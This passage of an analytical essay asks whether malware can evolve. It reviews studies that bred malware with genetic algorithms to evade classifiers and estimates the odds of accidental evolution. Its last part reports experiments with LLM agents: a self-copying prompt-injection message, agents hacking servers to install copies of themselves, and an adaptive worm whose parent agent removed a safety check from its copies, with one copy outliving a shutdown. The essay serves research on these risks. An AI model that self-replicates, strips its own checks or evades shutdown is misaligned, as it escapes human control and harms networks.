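The last condition is especially important because a long replicator is much less likely to arise by chance. In one invented language, a single byte could copy itself, and almost all runs produced replicators that took over within 1,000 rounds. The 8080 replicators consisted of two bytes, repeated. By contrast, the shortest replicator that the team could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes. They designed a variant of SUBLEQ in which 25 bytes were enough, but still saw none arise in billions of executions. When they put in a replicator by hand, its descendants often took over quickly, which shows that the environment could support replicators even though one was very unlikely to arise there by chance.

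Gradual change can make the search for a first replicator slower. When Knierim and colleagues repeatedly changed about one byte in 100, finding one took 440 million attempts on average, compared with 29 million using completely new random programs. With gradual change, most of the programs tested were nearly identical to ones that had already failed. Selection cannot act until something replicates, so before then a program that is almost a replicator has no advantage over one that is far from being one.

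Of the media malware has used, Word macros came closest to the conditions in the soups, because Word ran many of them automatically and made copying easy.

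## Malware bred by genetic algorithms in research

Real malware had very little inherited variation that was both random and survivable. A laboratory can supply both that variation and the selection, and since 2009 several research groups have bred malware with *genetic algorithms*. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions and gives each a *fitness* score. The best scorers become parents. The algorithm makes offspring by mixing parts of two parents (*crossover*) and making occasional random changes (*mutation*), then scores the offspring and repeats. To find a short route through 20 towns, for example, it could start with 100 random routes, keep the ten shortest and fill the next generation with altered versions of those. A person has to write the scoring rule and decide which changes to allow, but doesn't need to know the answer in advance.

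### New combinations of Bagle

In *Evolvable Malware* (2009), Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues reported what they believed was the first experiment in evolving computer viruses. They analysed 15 variants of the Bagle email worm and represented each as a genome of 14 features, such as the subject line of its emails, the date after which it stopped working and the security programs it shut down.

The researchers collected the values of each feature in a "gene library" and drew a random starting population from it. Crossover could then give an offspring the subject line of one parent and the expiry date of the other. With five values for each feature, the library would define about 6 billion possible worms, but all of them would be Bagle with different settings.

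Fitness was the average resemblance to a known variant across the 14 features:

F = (f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>14</sub>) / 14

An offspring that matched a known variant exactly in ten features and not at all in the other four would score 10/14, or about 0.71. The researchers used some variants to guide the breeding and held others back as a test. After 500 generations, average resemblance was 0.79 to 0.96 for the variants that guided the breeding and 0.42 to 0.61 for the held-out ones. In the largest populations, of 2,000, about half the offspring matched held-out variants.

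Noreen and colleagues took these matches as proof of evolution because the held-out variants had played no part in the scoring. But they also say that the library contained every value the Bagle family could use, so it presumably included the held-out variants' values, and the algorithm only had to combine them. It is also unclear how close a match had to be, since the average resemblance to those variants was only around a half.

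To check the offspring, the researchers scanned a sample with two antivirus programs. AVG flagged 98.98% of the sample. Symantec's program identified 26.64% as Bagle, labelled another 14.46% as a different virus, Sality, and missed the rest. The researchers acknowledged that only running an unknown offspring could show whether it was malware, but they reported no such test. A scanner can flag a worm that no longer runs, and a file it misses could be a new worm or a broken one.

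The experiment also favored worms that resembled known ones, which is nearly the opposite of selection in the wild, where antivirus programs remove such worms.

### PDFs that fooled two classifiers

Later studies selected variants for their ability to evade detection, which is closer to the pressure real malware faces. The detector was usually a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell malicious files from harmless ones. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) tested two classifiers for PDF documents, PDFrate and Hidost.

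They started with 500 malicious PDFs that both classifiers caught. Their software randomly deleted, inserted or replaced parts of a document, taking new parts from three harmless PDFs. It then opened each variant in an isolated virtual machine and counted it as broken if its network activity no longer matched the original's.

For each of the 500 documents, the search found working variants that PDFrate classified as harmless, and it did the same for Hidost. The PDFrate run took about a week on one desktop computer and produced 16,985 successful variants. The same single change worked on 155 of the documents, while the hardest 100 needed sequences of 48 to 354 changes.

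This result is much more impressive than the Bagle experiment's, but the software replaced every broken variant with the original document or one of the best variants so far. If 90% of altered copies were broken, about 43 in a population of 48 would fail, but the software would replace them and the next generation would start with 48 working variants. A virus in the wild that made five altered copies of itself, with the same failure rate, would produce an average of half a working copy and soon die out.

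The search could also use the classifiers' detailed scores. PDFrate rates each document from 0 to 1 and normally treats anything above 0.5 as malicious. If a change lowers a document's score from 0.99 to 0.80, the software can keep that variant as a parent and build on it. A scanner on somebody's computer would normally block both versions, so the first change would bring no advantage. This obstacle, which the experiment removed, is a large part of what makes cumulative adaptation hard outside the laboratory.

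The most important restriction was the test for broken variants. It required each variant to do what its ancestor had done, so a document that had acquired a new and better form of attack would have failed. The test suited Xu and colleagues' aim, which was to find out how easily an attacker could disguise a given piece of malware, but it meant that the experiment could only produce new disguises.

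### Broken offspring

Running every variant is slow, so many researchers instead rely on changes that are supposed to preserve the malware's behaviour. In *Evolving malware variants as antigens for antivirus systems*, Murali, Thangavel and Velayutham (2023) used rewriting rules of this kind to breed variants of Timid, a 264-byte virus. They selected for variants that differed from one another, to give antivirus companies more varied examples to learn from.

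Such rules don't always work. Several recent papers treat this as a central problem, including *Phantomware* (2026), which lists preserving a program's function as a key challenge for every method of generating working variants. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the researchers ran ten variants whose changes should all have been safe, and only eight worked properly. Murali and colleagues report that 53% of the variants from a 2019 system by Castro and colleagues were corrupt. According to *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), another system, MDEA, didn't test whether its offspring worked.

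Whether the variants still run matters for interpreting success rates. A classifier may well label a program harmless if it can't run, and that label is correct. If a study reports that 80% of its variants escaped detection but half of those don't run, only 40% of the variants both run and escape detection.

### Experiments in 2026

Hrdonka and Jureček (2026), in *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, used a simplified genetic algorithm to modify Linux malware. They allowed 12 kinds of change, all designed to preserve the program's function, and left out crossover because it easily corrupts programs. MalConv, a neural network that detects malware, misclassified 67.74% of the resulting variants. Testing more fully whether the variants still ran was left for future work.

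The success rate fell to 3.87% when the algorithm could insert little except random data, and to zero when it could only swap the program's own instructions and registers for equivalents. Most of the success therefore depended on material that the researchers' software had selected for the purpose. The search was also short, with at most three rounds of changes by default.

Selection contributed even less in *Evaluating Endpoint Detection Robustness Against Genetic Algorithm Driven Code Transformations* (Minja and Ndibwile, 2026). Minja and Ndibwile started with a ready-made program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and used a genetic algorithm to search for the best combination of ready-made disguises. Offspring that no longer worked scored zero. None of 62 antivirus scanners flagged the best version, but it appeared in the first generation, before selection could have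 had much effect, and the run stopped after the fifth generation without improving on it. A random draw from the same list of disguises might have done about as well.

The winner's score of 0.85 for avoiding suspicious behaviour is also doubtful, because the software assigned exactly that value by default when its behaviour test was unavailable.

In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) objected that such experiments measure fitness with a number the researchers compute, and tried to let the environment determine fitness instead. On an isolated network, defensive software searched for copies of an experimental malware program and shut down any it found. The variants ran the same program with different settings, such as the timing of their actions.

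Every variant survived conventional defences without setting off an alert, but a much tougher defence killed all nine variants. Because the variants in each of these rounds all had the same outcome, selection could not favour any of them. Luo then delayed the most destructive part of the defence and made more of the program's behaviour adjustable. In the fourth round, one of eight variants survived all three of its ten-minute runs.

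Luo credits blind selection with finding this variant, but I would give most of the credit to the experimental design. The eight variants look like a planned comparison, with an unaltered control, several partly altered versions and a "full" version that combined the changes and won. The environment did decide which variants survived, which is a real advance on the earlier studies. But Luo measured survival, activity and completed tasks without counting descendants, so a variant that spread better would have gained no particular advantage.

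### What was left to chance

The table shows what the researchers supplied in each of these experiments.

| Study | Starting malware | Permitted changes | Check that offspring worked | Selection criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noreen and colleagues | 15 Bagle variants, described by 14 features | New combinations of values from a library | Scans by two antivirus programs | Resemblance to known variants |
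| Xu and colleagues | 500 malicious PDFs | Deleting, inserting or replacing parts | Opening each one in a virtual machine | A classifier's score |
| Hrdonka and Jureček | Existing Linux malware | 12 changes meant to preserve function | Mainly the design of the changes | A classifier's score |
| Minja and Ndibwile | A ready-made remote-control program | Combinations of ready-made disguises | Running each one | Detection results, function and size |
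| Luo | A purpose-built program | Different settings | Completed tasks | Survival against live defences |

In all five, the researchers or their software also copied the variants or put them in place. Many of the samples, including the PDFs, weren't self-copying programs.

The permitted changes were mostly selected, placed and combined at random. The PDF experiment left the most to chance, since a mutation could hit any part of a document, and Luo's left the least. These studies are therefore examples of breeding and give little idea of how malware would evolve without a breeder.

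None of these papers reports a function that the researchers hadn't supplied. The engineering reading predicts this, but the result supports it only weakly. Most of the experiments either deliberately held function constant or offered a fixed set of settings, so they had almost no way to produce a new function.

### Larger steps between working programs

In the breeding experiments, changes that used larger, ready-made units often left the malware working, as Iliopoulos and colleagues expected. This supports one part of the medium reading.

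Even in the system that Castro and colleagues built, 47% of the variants were not corrupt, which is well above most estimates of the share of random machine-code changes that are neutral. In the PDF experiment, a document could go through hundreds of changes and still carry out its original attack.

How well connected working programs are depends on how much a single step can change. Two versions may differ in thousands of bytes, with nearly every version in between broken, and still be one step apart if a step can move a whole working part. Tests that change one byte at a time miss these connections, so they make working malware programs look more isolated from one another than they are.

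However, the paths these researchers found led from one disguise to another. PDFs also make such paths easier to find, because a document can gain or lose a lot of content without affecting the attack it carries. These results don't show that equally good paths lead to a new way of spreading. New ways of reproducing did appear in Tierra, but Tierra kept any program that reproduced, whatever else it did, and none of these malware experiments selected programs that way.

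To evolve outside the laboratory, malware also needs a source of larger changes. Word accidentally provided one by letting viruses pick up each other's macros, but machine-code malware has depended almost entirely on its authors for new working parts.

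## What fifty years without an evolved worm can show

Nobody has documented a worm or virus that evolved outside a laboratory, in the sense of several useful accidental changes building on one another. How much we can infer from this depends on how many chances there were for it to happen. Rolling a die twice without getting a six is unremarkable, but if there is still no six after 100 rolls, the die is almost certainly loaded.

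If a hypothesis predicts an average of λ rare, independent events, the chance of seeing none is e<sup>−λ</sup>, where e is about 2.718.

| Events expected (λ) | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 |

Fifty years without seeing an evolved worm can be strong evidence that they don't arise often, but it is almost useless for telling whether they arise rarely or never. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the expected number of evolved worms by now is 3 or 0.01. The chance of seeing none is 5% in the first case and 99% in the second, so seeing none moves the odds to about 20 to 1 in favour of the second. But if the choice is between 0.01 expected worms and exactly zero, the chances of seeing none are 99% and 100%, and the odds hardly move.

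### The rule of three

When three events are expected, the chance of seeing none is 5%. A rate above 3/*n* would therefore make it unlikely to see no events in *n* trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without one, a surgeon can say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below 1%.

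Fifty years without an evolved worm put the rate below about 0.06 a year, or one every 17 years. A rate just under that limit would still give a 45% chance of at least one evolved worm in the next decade.

The limit also holds only if conditions stayed constant and somebody would have noticed an evolved worm. Conditions have changed greatly since Creeper, which could run at only about 28 sites. If only the last 30 years offered a realistic chance, the limit rises to 0.1 a year. If investigators would also have caught only half the cases, it doubles to 0.2.

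The probability that the true rate is below the 95% confidence limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what we believed before looking at the record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses this dependence. Suppose somebody expected about one evolved worm per century, with higher rates exponentially less likely. Before looking at the record, they would have been 95% sure that the rate was below 0.03 a year. After fifty years without an evolved worm, they would be 95% sure that it was below 0.02, so most of their confidence came from their initial beliefs.

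### Counting copies instead of years

It is better to count copies than years, because every copy is an opportunity for an error. A rough estimate multiplies four factors:

λ = copies made × undetected errors per copy × viable share × improving share

The viable share is the fraction of altered copies that can still replicate generation after generation. The improving share is the fraction of these viable copies that spread better than the original. This λ therefore counts single improvements, which are only the first step of cumulative adaptation.

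The values below are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works:

| Factor | Machine-code malware | Word macro viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Copies made | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Undetected errors per copy | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Viable share | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 0.3 |
| Improving share | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| **λ** | **0.01** | **3** |

On these values, a trillion copies of machine-code malware contain 100,000 errors, which produce 100 viable variants and an average of 0.01 improved ones. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that no improved variant has been seen. Macro viruses made only a billion copies but produced 30,000 viable variants, three of them improved, so seeing no improved macro virus would be significant evidence.

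### How often copies go wrong

Some of these factors have been measured, and the best measurements are of errors. On the internet, each packet normally carries a 16-bit checksum. Stone and Partridge found that about 1 packet in 30,000 failed this check. The receiving computer throws such packets away, but a random error has about 1 chance in 65,536 of producing a matching checksum. At that rate, damage gets through about once in 2 billion packets. A worm of 4 kilobytes, the size of Code Red, needs three packets, so about 1.5 copies in a billion would arrive altered. Real errors follow patterns, and Stone and Partridge identified nearly 100 of them, so the true figure could be quite different.

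Disks make errors too. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises a 2007 study by the physics laboratory CERN, which wrote about 97 petabytes of data and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, or about one byte in a billion. Multiplying this rate by the 4,000 bytes in a small worm would not give the worm's chance of a useful mutation, because there were only 500 errors. If those errors account for all the damage, each ruined about 256 kilobytes on average, which is enough to destroy a small worm instead of changing it slightly.

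Errors in memory are more likely to change a single bit. Nightingale, Douceur and Orgovan (2011), in *Cycles, Cells and Platters*, studied crash reports from about a million consumer PCs. Among machines with at least 30 days of running time, 1 in 1,700 crashed because one bit had flipped in the roughly 30 megabytes holding the core of the operating system. In one case, the flip turned a one-byte instruction into a two-byte one, and the processor began running unrelated code.

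Bautista-Gomez, Zyulkyarov and colleagues tested more than 900 small computers without error correction for *Unprotected Computing*. After excluding one broken machine, they found over 55,000 memory errors in a year, more than 99.9% of them on three machines. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* reports much higher rates for a large fleet of servers, at 25,000 to 70,000 errors per megabit per billion hours. Servers usually correct such errors, but home computers usually can't.

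Processors can also cause errors. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1 in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres sometimes gives wrong results without warning. A typical faulty chip gave one wrong output per 1,200 hours of testing.

The table converts these measurements into rough chances of damage to a 4-kilobyte program. The assumed value of 10<sup>−7</sup> is 100 in a billion.

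| Source of error | Chance of damage, in billionths |
|---|---|
| Network transfer | 1.5 per copy |
| Writing to disk | About 1 per copy |
| Processor, if copying takes one second | About 0.2 per copy |
| Memory of a home PC | About 0.1 per hour |
| Unprotected memory, all machines | About 20 per hour |
| Unprotected memory, without the three worst machines | About 0.01 per hour |
| Server memory before correction | About 800 to 2,200 per hour |

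The home PC figure assumes that each machine ran for exactly 30 days. Longer running times would lower it, and flips that caused no crash would raise it. Even so, most copies of machine-code malware were probably more accurate than I assumed. With one error per billion copies, λ drops from 0.01 to 0.0001.

Chess adds that a machine-code virus has to copy itself almost perfectly to spread well. A virus with an error-prone copying routine would have produced plenty of variation but too few working copies.

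Errors also tend to repeat. Two of the three bad machines in the unprotected-memory study produced over 5,000 errors between them, always in the same bit on each machine. A virus copied thousands of times on such a machine might yield only one new variant. The third machine corrupted more than 11,000 memory locations, nearly always by turning a 1 into a 0, as the ARPANET's faulty hardware had in 1980. The formula e<sup>−λ</sup> assumes independent events. If improvements come in clumps, the absence of an evolved worm is more likely than the formula suggests, and is therefore even weaker evidence.

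### How many copies there were

The number of copies a worm makes depends on whether we count every copy sent or only those that infect a computer. Each of Slammer's probes contained the whole worm, and Moore and colleagues put its peak rate at more than 55 million probes a second. At that rate, it would have sent a trillion copies in about five hours. But they recorded only about 75,000 infected machines, and a damaged copy can't replicate unless it reaches a computer it can infect.

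Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in a day. A trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) infections would take nearly 3 million outbreaks of that size. File viruses could reach a trillion more easily, with 1,000 infected files on each of a billion computers, but I still think the figure is generous.

For macro viruses, we can skip the first three factors because antivirus researchers counted thousands of viable variants directly. If we take 3,000 and keep the improving share at 10<sup>−4</sup>, λ is 0.3, which gives a 74% chance of seeing no improved variant. There were probably more variants than the catalogues list, so a λ between 0.3 and 3 seems reasonable.

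The macro virus record also includes a possible case of improvement, since accidental changes may have helped the CAP virus. The WildList could easily have missed other variants with a modest advantage. If it would have revealed only one improved variant in three, then even under the higher estimate we should expect to have seen just one.

### The factor that matters most

The factors multiply, so a tenfold error in any of them changes λ tenfold. The improving share matters most because it is the factor we know least about. Nobody has measured it for real malware. If none of 3,000 macro variants spread better than its parent, the rule of three puts the share below about 1 in 1,000. But it could be one in a million, and then even 30,000 variants would give a λ of only 0.03.

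By comparison, the viable share of machine-code changes is fairly well known, although estimates range from well under 1% to at least 10%. At 10%, λ for machine code would be 1 instead of 0.01, and there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no evolved worm.

The improving share also depends on the kind of improvement. Suppose a scanner looks for a particular 16-byte sequence in a 1,000-byte virus. About 1.6% of random one-byte changes will fall in that sequence, and those that leave the virus working will hide it from the scanner. If the sequence tolerates damage as well as the rest of the virus, the 100 viable variants in the estimate should include one or two that escape detection. So it isn't surprising that corruption hid a CIH virus from most scanners. Random changes that give a virus a new way to spread must be far rarer, and their share could easily be much lower than 10<sup>−4</sup>.

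### The second step

Cumulative adaptation needs at least two improvements in the same line of descent. Under the values assumed for macro viruses, each copy has a 3 in a billion chance of being an improved variant. If an improved variant makes 10 million copies before it dies out, the expected number of further improvements among them is 0.03. Three such variants give 0.09, so the chance of seeing no two-step adaptation is 91%. For machine code, the same calculation gives an expected number of about one in a billion.

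Even someone who expected three improved macro viruses should therefore not be surprised that none went on to evolve. On these figures, malware had very few real chances to adapt, which fits the medium reading, rather than the great many failed chances assumed in the engineering reading. But accurate copying explains this scarcity at least as much as the brittleness of machine code does.

### Short outbreaks and few generations

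The estimate is probably too high in another respect, because it treats every copy as an equally good opportunity. The internet measurement centre CAIDA found that Slammer's population doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, while Code Red's took about 37 minutes. But growing from one machine to 75,000, as Slammer did, takes only about 16 doublings, and Code Red needed between 18 and 19 to reach 359,000. By comparison, the bacteria that evolved to feed on citrate took some 31,500 generations.

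Most of the errors also come too late for a faster variant to gain much. In a population that keeps doubling until it runs out of machines to infect, about half of all infections happen in the last doubling and three quarters in the last two. A variant that arises two doublings before the end and grows 10% faster will leave only about 15% more descendants than an ordinary copy. To gain more, it would need a steady supply of new or newly cleaned machines.

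Patching a flaw removes the supply of computers that a worm can infect through it. The patch also blocks the worm's variants, unless a variant can get in another way. Some malware also limited how long it could keep running. Bagle variants had an expiry date, and the Witty worm of 2004, according to CAIDA, kept damaging its host's disk until the machine was restarted or crashed permanently.

Conficker lasted much longer. *Post-mortem of a Zombie* reports that nearly a million machines remained infected six years after defenders took control of its update system, although its creators had abandoned it. If each of a million infections had produced one new infection a month for all six years, there would have been 72 million new copies, about seven of them altered at the assumed error rate. If one altered copy in 1,000 is viable, Conficker would probably never have produced a viable variant,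 let alone a better one.

### A separate count for spontaneous origin

The chance that a worm arises without a parent worm depends on how many different pieces of code computers run by accident and what fraction of those pieces can copy themselves. The number of copies of existing worms doesn't affect it.

Researchers have measured this fraction in Avida, the system for evolving programs. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) reports tests of all of the about 8 billion possible programs with five, six or seven instructions, none of which could replicate. With eight instructions, a random search had found six replicators in a billion programs. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) reports 36,171 replicators among all 5.43 trillion possible nine-instruction programs, or about 7 in a billion.

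Longer replicators aren't necessarily harder to find. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) describes a search that found 58 replicators among a billion random programs of 15 instructions. If only one program of that length could replicate, finding it at a billion tries a second would take about 50,000 years. The search was much easier because a program needs only some of its instructions to be right to replicate, and many different programs contain those instructions.

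None of these fractions applies to another language. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) explains that the density of replicators depends on the instruction set, and that Avida's instruction set has changed since 1993. Avida's designers originally assumed that replicators were too rare to find by chance, and wrote one by hand.

In a system where programs modify one another, the count has to include their interactions. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started their soup with about 131,000 random programs. If each took part in one interaction per round, a run of 16,000 rounds tested about a billion combinations. Roughly 60% of runs produced no replicator, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5. A single run without a replicator would therefore have been very weak evidence that replicators couldn't arise, whereas ten such runs in a row would have had only a 0.6% chance of occurring.

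Ordinary computers seldom run random bytes, but suppose a billion of them had each run one random string a day for fifty years, or about 18 trillion attempts. If five particular bytes were enough for a replicator, about 17 should have appeared. If it took six, the expected number falls to 0.065, and every further byte divides it by 256. So the absence of an evolved worm would rule out only replicators of about five bytes or fewer, while Slammer, a very small worm, had 376. This calculation also leaves out replicators that arise when working parts combine in an unforeseen way. For example, two lost bits were enough to produce the ARPANET's runaway messages, because the network already did the copying.

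### When the record applies to a new system

The limit of 0.06 evolved worms a year applies to a new kind of software only if it is about as likely to adapt as past malware was. The individual factors in that likelihood can differ as long as their product is about the same. The software would also have to spread for about as many generations, and people would have to be about as likely to notice a success.

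Macro viruses show how easily this can fail. They ran on the same computers as machine-code viruses, in the same decade, yet on the assumed values the change of language raised λ by a factor of 300, even with a thousandth as many copies. A limit calculated in 1994 from two decades of machine-code malware would have been a poor guide to the macro viruses that appeared in 1995.

If the old record doesn't apply, the only evidence about a new system is its own record. Two years without an evolved worm would put the rate below 1.5 a year, which is little reassurance.

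A self-copying language-model agent that edits its own code would most obviously differ from ordinary malware in how often its copies are altered, because it wouldn't have to wait for a hardware fault. If one copy in ten contained an edit, the rate would be a million times what I assumed for machine code. With only a million copies, half of the edited ones viable, and the improving share still 10<sup>−4</sup>, λ would be 5. I invented these values, as I did the earlier ones, but they show that a modest number of agents could have more chances to improve than a trillion copies of ordinary malware.

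The viable and improving shares would probably change as well, because an agent can test an edit before passing it on. How much depends on what language models can do, and hardware faults in old viruses are no evidence about that. But other differences would limit the number of copies and generations. A capable language model is vastly larger than any worm, so an agent that carries its own model is slower to copy and needs a more powerful computer. An agent that relies on a company's model can lose its access.

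Programmers improved malware constantly, and Conficker went through three versions in about three months. For a software agent that edits itself deliberately, those successes are a closer comparison than the failure of random errors to produce an evolved worm.

Anyone unsure which comparison is right has to allow for both. Suppose you are 80% confident that the record of undirected change applies to a new system, in which case the risk over the next decade is close to zero, and you would otherwise put the risk at 30%. Your overall estimate should then be about 6%. Another fifty years of ordinary malware without an evolved worm would hardly lower that estimate, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the record doesn't apply to the new system.

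## Whether language models remove the barrier to evolving malware

Ordinary malware had few chances to evolve because errors were rare and its code broke easily. A language model might remove both obstacles. It can follow instructions in ordinary language, which tolerate rewording far better than machine code tolerates a flipped bit. It can also repair a copy that doesn't run, or devise a new way to spread that random errors would almost never produce.

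For example, a model will probably do the same thing whether it reads "copy this folder to the next computer" or "put this folder on another machine". If most changes are this harmless, a replicator made of such instructions would have a very high viable share.

For malware to evolve, the changes must also pass to later copies and affect how well those copies spread. If a worm finds a new way into one computer but then sends on a copy of its original program, later copies don't inherit the adaptation.

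A self-copying agent can pass on up to three things. The *weights* are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. The *harness* is the ordinary program that runs the model in a loop and connects it to its tools. The third is text, such as the agent's instructions and notes. Experiments since 2025 have copied all three, though not always together. These three parts differ a lot in how easily they change.

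### Instructions that models reword

The best evidence on rewording comes from *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested a self-copying message. The message told an agent to store it among its standing instructions and pass it on to other agents. The agents ran OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent program, on an isolated network. The researchers tried five language models, three routes for the message and three tasks for an infected agent to carry out, with 50 trials of each combination. In 63% of the 2,250 trials, the message stayed among the agent's standing instructions, took effect after a restart and appeared in the agent's messages to others.

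On two of the routes, the text travelled as a file, either on a web page or in an add-on that agents could install. On the third, the infected agent wrote the text out itself, so every copy passed through a language model. Zhang and colleagues then ran 30 chains of infection for each route and stopped them after five hops:

| How the text travelled | Success per hop | Average length of chain |
|---|---|---|
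| In an add-on | 96% | 4.8 hops |
| On a web page | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| Written out by the agent | 74% | 3.0 hops |

The 74% is very high for a replicator that changes as it spreads. Sperl's data suggest that x86 code survives about 12% of random changes, and Redcode survived less than 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because some of the agents' copies may have arrived unaltered and some hops failed for other reasons. The sending agent also limited changes by checking the recipient's version word for word and sending corrections.

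The changes that did get through mostly made the text worse. It sounded less authoritative, for example when "Coordinator directive" became "Peer suggestion", and its instructions became vaguer. In single trials, which started from the researchers' own wording, this route had succeeded 96% of the time on MiniMax-M2.5, the study's default model.

The text replicated, its variations passed to later copies, and some of them affected how well it spread. This nearly meets all of Lewontin's conditions. But each chain was a single line of descent, so there was no stronger version to replace a weakened one. If every infected agent had passed the text to five others, the copies with the firmest wording would probably have left the most descendants. Selection might then have slowed the decline, or even reversed it. That experiment would test the medium reading much better than anything in the malware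 record.

Selection might also favour the routes that leave the text unchanged. At the measured rates, about 82% of add-on chains would survive five hops, compared with 22% of reworded ones. The result would resemble Sperl's first long run, in which copies that had stopped mutating took over.

### Whole models copied exactly

Other researchers have had agents copy the model as well. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 32 agents, each built on a different model, to set up a working copy of themselves on a simulated computer they could access. The copy had to run separately from the original and respond to requests. Each agent got ten attempts and no step-by-step instructions, and 11 of the 32 succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123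 billion.

Pan and colleagues mainly tested models that anyone can download, because a copy that relies on a company's model isn't really independent.

In May 2026 the research group Palisade added a break-in. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to get into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model there, along with its harness and prompt. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused:

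| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Runs | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 |
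| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |

Refusals greatly lowered some of these rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. Success rates rose steeply from one release to the next, so newer models would probably do better.

The agents running on Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. This demonstrates skill at installing models rather than self-replication. Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, but the Qwen model it installed succeeded 19% of the time, so the parent's ability did not pass to the next generation.

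The Qwen agents copied themselves, and some of their copies made further copies. In the main series of tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each, it would get through all three about once in 1,000 times. Air and colleagues kept the series going by saving a successful copy and starting many new runs from it. They also showed Qwen3.6-27B copying itself in an unbroken chain across three further machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

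These copies differed in minor ways, such as where the agent put files and how it started the model. The weights and the prompt were meant to be the same in every copy. A badly installed copy might be worse at making the next one, which could help explain the falling success rates, but the servers also had different weaknesses, which could have affected the rates too.

Random damage to the weights is unlikely to supply useful variation. At the error rate CERN measured on its disks, a copy of the larger Qwen model, which takes up about 119 gigabytes, would contain over 100 damaged bytes on average. But the errors CERN found came in large clumps, so only about one copy in 2,000 would contain any. Even then, the damage would be as random as in any other file and unlikely to make the model better at spreading.

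### A worm that plans each attack

A traditional worm carries a fixed list of ways into a computer. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one that uses a language model to examine each machine, guess its weaknesses, and try something else if the guess is wrong. They tested it on an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, workstations and small connected devices, each with at least one planted weakness.

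The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, each time releasing a single copy of the worm and leaving it alone for seven days. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses per run, gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4. A typical run reached five generations of copies, and two runs reached seven.

The worm used an unmodified 2025 model that anyone could download and that was small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU. Much of the worm's success came from its harness. The model often made mistakes when setting up copies unaided, so Guan and colleagues gave it ready-made tools for packaging the worm and starting it on a new machine. With these tools, the worm installed a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. The model mainly handled cases where the standard installation failed.

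In the main runs, all the copies shared a pool of GPUs, so only the harness and its text spread. In a separate test, the worm installed its own model on a machine with a GPU in 22 of 32 attempts.

The worm could also use information newer than its model. Three machines had flaws that became public only after the model was trained. The researchers supplied published information about these flaws, and 41 of 67 attempts on the machines succeeded. A worm like this can therefore improve without any change to its weights or harness. But the improvement would come from the people who publish and supply the information, and it would be equally available to every copy.

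### What one copy learns and what its descendants inherit

Most of the adaptation in this experiment happened within one copy's reasoning. Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and two thirds of the failures came from malformed code. A change that breaks a virus ends that line of descent, but when the agent wrote code that didn't work, it lost some time and tried again. If it gave up, another copy could try the same machine later.

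Copies did share some of what they learned. Each new copy learned from its parent which machines were left to attack, and all the copies pooled the passwords they found. This is a kind of inheritance, but it gives selection little to act on. If every copy has the same passwords, the passwords give no lineage an advantage over the others. They would also be useless on another network.

In one run, the researchers accidentally packaged the worm with a file containing administrator passwords for the whole test network. The agents found the passwords, shared them, and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the agents down but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. The researchers left this run out of their results. It is a clear case of retained information making a replicator spread faster, but the information came from the researchers' mistake, and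 the worm needed no new ability to use it.

The worm also occasionally changed its own program, which is more relevant to evolution. Guan and colleagues had not told it to improve itself. When a faulty safety check stopped copies from starting on certain operating systems, the parent agent sometimes found the check, removed it from the copy and tried again successfully. The outer containment held throughout.

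Ordinary malware lacked this kind of repair. The parent turned a copy that could not run into one that could. If the repaired copy passed on its altered program, its descendants would also run on the systems where the original failed. That would be a useful inherited change that no person had planned, although an AI system designed it. The researchers report these edits as anecdotes and don't compare how many descendants the edited and unedited copies left.

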